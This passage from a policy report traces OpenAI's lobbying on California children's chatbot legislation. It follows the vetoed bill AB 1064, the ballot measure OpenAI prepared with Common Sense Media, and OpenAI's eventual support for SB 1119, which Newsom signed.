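Yet KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*, published in January 2026, said that lobbyists for OpenAI and other tech groups had "actively opposed" the bill. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, linked the claim to its earlier story on the veto but did not describe a specific letter or meeting. The Tech Oversight Project reported that OpenAI had denied ever officially registering opposition. It called the denial "probably" false but did not quote the denial or give evidence against it.

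Both reports can be true, because OpenAI's lobbyists could have pressed legislators or the governor's staff to stop the bill without registering a position. The denial, as the Tech Oversight Project relayed it, was only about registering. OpenAI may also have registered a position after April, which could be checked against the position lists in the September floor analyses.

Most likely, OpenAI worked privately against AB 1064, or at least for changes to it, and left public opposition to trade associations. The evidence for this is mainly KQED's brief report and how much the bill would have affected ChatGPT. A letter or an account of a meeting would be much stronger evidence.

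TechNet, an association whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the request that Newsom veto AB 1064 and thanked him when he did. This doesn't establish OpenAI's own position, because members don't always agree with their association. Anthropic supported SB 53 while TechNet opposed it unless amended, and OpenAI praised SB 243 after TechNet had opposed it. But OpenAI's membership helped sustain a group that was fighting AB 1064, and OpenAI could benefit from the veto without signing the veto request. If OpenAI disagreed with TechNet about the bill, it could have said so publicly, as Anthropic did on SB 53.

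### Bauer-Kahan's accusations

In September, before the veto, Bauer-Kahan complained about industry pressure, telling Lima-Strong that no opponent had ever before hired new lobbyists at the last minute to fight her. She did not say who had hired them.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was more direct in October. The day after the veto, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for "verified adults" from December and could take on more human-like personalities. Bauer-Kahan's office responded with a press release titled *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation*. The headline names OpenAI, but in her quoted statement Bauer-Kahan said only that "the tech industry" had lobbied against the bill, and she accused AI companies of choosing profits over children's lives. The release gives no details of what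 OpenAI's lobbyists did, so it adds little to KQED's report.

Altman had already answered part of the criticism in his post by limiting erotica to adults and tying it to better age checks. Bauer-Kahan's office replied that minors easily get around such checks. It also argued that age limits do nothing about chatbots that encourage emotional dependence, a problem closer to AB 1064's main concern.

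### The ballot measure

OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, then prepared competing ballot measures on children and chatbots. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to KQED, the act would have required companies to identify young users, protect them from emotional manipulation and targeted advertising, give parents more control, and undergo annual independent safety audits. The Attorney General would have enforced it. Lehane told KQED that OpenAI valued Common Sense Media's credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents.

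Nothing in the name of OpenAI's ballot committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, points to an AI company.

Padilla and Bauer-Kahan said the legislature still had work to do. Padilla also objected that the measure would put the rules in the state constitution, where they would be hard to update. In March a coalition of child-safety and technology policy groups published an open letter headed "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold.

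### OpenAI's support for SB 1119

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks later wrote SB 1119, which committee staff described as an attempt to build on the ballot measure's framework. OpenAI had therefore influenced the bill's starting point before taking a position on it. For a hearing on 1 July, staff listed Common Sense Media as a supporter and TechNet as opposed unless amended, but did not list OpenAI in either group.

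OpenAI announced its support for SB 1119 in the last days of the session. Its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), is dated 28 August. The bill passed three days later, and almost two weeks after the letter, Lehane included it among the four bills the company endorsed in September. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote that the company "strongly supports" the bill, including its independent audits.

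Altman had tried to speak to Newsom about the bill that same week, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, though a person familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that the two men did not speak directly that week. On 28 August legislators narrowed the situations in which families could sue AI companies. It is unclear whether OpenAI had anything to do with that change. By the time OpenAI's letter came, the bill was close to its final form and less threatening to the company than it had been.

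The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* describes the bill as passed, and three differences from AB 1064 stand out.

- **Access:** AB 1064 would have barred a chatbot that could foreseeably cause the listed harms. SB 1119 lets minors use companion chatbots, with default limits on time, notifications and memory that only a parent can change.
- **Harmful responses:** SB 1119 makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against self-harm content, sexual material, romantic role-play, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation. A company with good safeguards that occasionally fail has a defence it might not have had under AB 1064.
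- **Lawsuits:** Both bills allowed private suits, but SB 1119 limits them to certain violations, such as harmful responses or failing to notify parents.

SB 1119 is tougher than SB 243. It brings back independent audits, whose findings go to the Attorney General, and requires companies to assess risks before releasing a new companion chatbot. It also requires companies to use an age signal from a child's device or app store, which addresses much of the complaint about "actual knowledge".

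Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

OpenAI was already offering some of what the law would require. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls, break reminders and stricter content rules for users aged 13 to 17. It may still want changes to the law. SB 1119 restricts memory by default, but O'Leary called ChatGPT's memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers. She also wrote that putting the law into practice would bring "opportunities to improve key provisions".
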